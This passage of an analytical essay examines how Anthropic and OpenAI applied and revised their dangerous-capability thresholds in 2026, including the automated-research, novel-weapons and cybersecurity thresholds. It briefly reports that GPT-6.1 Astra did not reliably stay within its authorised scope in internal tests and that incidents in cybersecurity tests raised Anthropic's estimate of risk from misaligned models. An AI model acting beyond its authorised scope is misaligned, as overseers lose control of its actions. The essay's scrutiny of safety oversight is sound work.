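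Large tests draw the opposite complaint. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and writing down the rule takes little time or money by comparison. To avoid repeating trials with people for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial only when the prediction passes a preset threshold. The idea is attractive, but any such formula would have very little evidence behind it for now, because the few public evaluations they list use different tasks and mostly have no published data.

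Finally, nobody can register a threshold for an unforeseen danger. METR expects researchers to discover many new risks, and unexpected obstacles to those risks, as models improve. The EU's Code requires developers to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If this testing finds something alarming, the developer can add safeguards at once, regardless of the registered rule. The registration should also name the dangers that the tests covered, so that nobody mistakes ruling out a hacking risk for ruling out every risk from the model.

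## What AI developers did when results reached their thresholds

During 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced results that counted as warnings under each company's policy. In most cases no written rule specified what to conclude from the result, so staff had to judge what it meant. Anthropic also changed some of its criteria while its models were approaching them.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the automation of research

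When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. For a rule-out, Anthropic had used research tasks with evaluation thresholds set in advance, on the reasoning that a model that fails such tasks can't replace a researcher. Anthropic reports these scores for Opus 4.6:

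| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program for heavy computation | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Building a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21 and 22, in two versions |
| A second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.612 |
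| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated and no longer useful for ruling out the capability. That is reasonable, since a high score on such a test removes a reason for reassurance. But a high score doesn't show that the model can do a researcher's job, because the tasks leave out most of that job.

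The kernel result is the most worrying. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. The model's best result matched a little less than a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week with the experimental one. Anthropic takes this as a hint that current tools are limiting the model's performance, and the other scores could be too low for the same reason.

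Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that were inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model was already such a replacement or was likely to become one within the three months.

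Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who had said no. Following up only the positive answers could lower the number of yeses but not raise it, and would miss anyone among the eleven who had also misread the question.

The survey also had no prespecified threshold for ruling out the capability. Anthropic said only that it would expect a model with the capability to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of work. Readers could disagree about whether five out of 16 (31%) counts as many.

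In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) objects to asking people a yes-or-no question about whether the model could replace a researcher. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it could has to answer no, so 16 such people would also give a result of 0 out of 16. To minimize expected loss, a developer that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as needless safeguards should act when the probability of danger reaches 5%. If Anthropic had asked each person for a probability, it could have compared the answers with that threshold.

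Some of the other evidence for the rule-out is better. When Anthropic used the model, it failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. If a model can't do some of the tasks in a job, it can't fully automate the job. Staff also reported that the model had trouble managing week-long tasks and revising plans when it learned something new. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the model failed, or how many it would have had to complete to change the conclusion.

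Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6 but still gave the model roughly the safeguards that reaching the threshold would have required. AI R&D-4 requires the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic already applied, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" and prepared such a case anyway.

thezvi agreed with the release and largely accepted that the model was close to the threshold but not past it. He still thought that the decision process was breaking down, because Anthropic had answered saturated tests with a survey and executive judgment. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he quotes, went further. Barnett considered the decision contrary to the spirit of the original policy, which he thought would probably have required a temporary halt in development.

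### A looser threshold in the virology trial

Anthropic changed its public numerical threshold for one biological test. In the test, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 failures in the group with the model would be an important signal of growing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, after what it described as further analysis and consultation with experts.

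The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model reached neither threshold. The group with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, according to an outside summary of that model's evaluation chapter, *Section 2*. That would have triggered the old threshold, but it is far from the new one.

The new threshold may well be better. Someone who follows a protocol with four critical failures will probably not produce a virus, and no participant with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. The averages are also hard to compare across models, because Anthropic gave participants two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. But the original threshold was meant to give an early signal, and Anthropic could have kept it and added 1.8 as a second threshold closer to the real danger.

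Anthropic changed the threshold before Mythos Preview reached the old one, and it disclosed both values. It doesn't say whether it had already seen the Opus 4.6 results when it made the change. The verdict on those results was the same under either threshold, so the order matters less than it would have two months later.

### From binary verdicts to overall risk

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and first applied it to Mythos Preview, whose system card it published on 7 April. The new version puts less weight on whether a model is ruled in or out and more on the overall level of risk once safeguards are in place. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and each system card explains how a new model changes the assessment in those reports.

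Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it may spend less effort on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less for the risk. This fits the principle that a test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic considered its filters and access controls sufficient.

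The approach is harder to defend when the missing safeguards are the reason for having a threshold. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to Mythos. Such decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but outsiders can't tell from them which future result would make it do so again.

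An overall verdict of "low" risk is also open to interpretation. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The two labels have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

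The automated-research threshold also changed. By the time of the Opus 4.8 card in May, it concerned models that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. In a survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of better scaffolding. Anthropic would have had to explain those answers under the February threshold, but they no longer bore directly on the verdict under the later one.

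Mythos Preview also exceeded the best human performance on all of the automated research tasks. Anthropic therefore looked at how fast its models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. It divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one and got anything from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date at which it split the data. It judged that AI hadn't caused the acceleration, for four reasons:

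- It could trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The index reflected work done with earlier models, not with Mythos Preview.
- Making staff about four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.
- Early claims of large gains from AI hadn't held up when staff investigated them.

The third point is surely right, since research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. But a measure that can more than double depending on the date chosen can't settle a dispute unless the developer fixes the date in advance.

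### The new wording for novel weapons

In version 3.3 of the policy, Anthropic rewrote CB-2, the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic sets out both versions in the Opus 4.8 card. The main differences are these:

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
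| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it had always meant, but the change partly tightens the threshold, because a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 now counts. The fixed 2023 baseline also helps by guarding against "frog-boiling", in which a series of small increases goes unnoticed.

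But the change can also be read as a weakening, because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing any of them. In a trial with Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists designed novel biological workflows, and those with the model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had preregistered that it would need to see a significant difference and at least some complete successes. The second condition wasn't met, because graders found no plan that was highly creative or likely to succeed. Doubling an expert's score might count as significant help under the old wording, but it is far from replacing a world-leading specialist.

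Anthropic adds that its earlier arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. This doesn't answer the objection, because any model below the old threshold would also be below one that is harder to reach. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would have to argue that any model above the old threshold would also be above the new one.

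Neither version includes a number, and later verdicts have still depended on judgment. Anthropic decided "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, which hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some of the card's results. Graders estimated that the reports teams wrote with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

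thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. The trial could easily have supplied one. Anthropic could have registered, for instance, that a single report scoring at least 7 for feasibility would lead it to treat the model as having reached CB-2 until further testing. The weakness it reports would then have been a result under a rule, not a reason found afterwards.

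### A doubling in the pace of progress

The automated-research threshold eventually included a number. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the current policy treats the threshold as reached when a model can replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price, or when AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate.

To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" all this, so a forecast can be enough.

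Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both this threshold and the one for novel weapons. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

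METR, which had access to the private report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Describing that as "less than two" is correct but misleads readers about how close the company was to two.

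By November there were three estimates:

| Estimate | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 | not given |
| METR, from benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic, in the Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

The second estimate comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and the third from thezvi. All three are below two, so the threshold hadn't been reached under a rule based on the point estimate. Two of the estimates have intervals, and both intervals include two. The observed pace would therefore be in the grey zone under a rule that required the upper bound to be below two for a rule-out and the lower bound to be above two for a rule-in.

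Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 itself hadn't reached the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. thezvi accepts the CB-2 verdict but not this one. He points out that when Anthropic re-estimated the trend 100 times, 32 of the acceleration factors were two or higher. He is right that Anthropic can't confidently rule out from these results that the model reached the threshold, but they don't establish that it did. The factor alone also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR attributes most of it to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

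The day after the card's release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It did so in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, and based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner traces how the wording had changed:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
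- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and the prospectus said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it.

The card and the prospectus don't contradict each other, because the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the card would have missed the more worrying information in the prospectus.

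Letting an expectation trigger the threshold makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. If Anthropic waited for a doubling to show clearly in the scores, the next models might already exist. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. A rule could name the forecasters and the period in advance, and treat the threshold as met if, say, their median forecast for the next 12 months is at least a doubling.

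Outsiders also can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

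That second argument has some merit, because speeding up competitors would worsen the risk that METR was measuring. It applies less well to the verdict, since Anthropic could publish the estimated factor and its forecast without revealing which research methods had produced the speedup.

Even people at METR disagree about the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Informed people can evidently disagree even about a numerical threshold if the rule doesn't also specify the baseline, the measure and how to treat uncertainty.

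The response to meeting the threshold is less definite than the threshold itself. Zinner describes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic has also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei called the delay a proactive step to meet a higher standard and said no incident had prompted it. The delay of at least six weeks is a real competitive disadvantage because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

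### OpenAI's verdicts on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached it. The criterion was public beforehand, but it is stated in words and applying it requires judgment, so nobody outside OpenAI could have derived either announcement from a test score.

OpenAI responded cautiously while the result was uncertain, pausing some internal work before it reached a verdict. The verdict was also inconvenient for the company, which suggests that flexible criteria don't always produce the answer a developer wants.

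OpenAI was rewriting its framework between the two announcements, so anyone who wants to confirm that it judged Astra by the same standard both times has to compare dated versions of the framework.

Less is known about the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported description doesn't include how often the model overstepped, which could be one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

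This standard also concerns what a model does without being asked, so a capability threshold doesn't cover it. A rule for it would need to measure a separate outcome, such as the share of runs in which the model acts outside its instructions. By the zero-success rule, showing that this share is below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent runs without a violation.

### Necessary judgment or a convenient standard

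The more favourable reading of these decisions is that developers used judgment in place of tests that had stopped working. This fits the case of Opus 4.6 well. If Anthropic had treated the kernel threshold as decisive, it would have declared that the model could replace a researcher, which few people believed, even among critics of its process.

A less favourable reading is that flexible criteria let developers reach the conclusions they preferred. Several changes at Anthropic fit this reading. The company lowered the number of critical failures that would count as a warning, stopped asking whether a model could replace one junior researcher, and began to ask whether a model could substitute for scarce specialists rather than whether it gave significant help. Each change made the threshold harder to reach as models were approaching it.

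The timing is suspicious but not conclusive. An honest developer would also find a threshold's flaws when a model gets near it, because there is little reason to look closely at a threshold that every model is far from reaching. Some changes also made thresholds stricter, such as the lower level of harm in CB-2.

A better way to tell the two readings apart is to ask whether the developer said in advance which result under the new criterion would count against it. Anthropic didn't do so for the staff survey, and it has set no number for CB-2. It did so for the pace of progress, the only one of the three cases in which it declared the threshold met.

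Outsiders also need enough time to form their own view. The UK's AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, didn't have enough time to assess the model formally, according to thezvi. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and included interviews and unpublished data. With that access, METR could support the company's view that the risk was low and still dispute its account of how close it was to the threshold.
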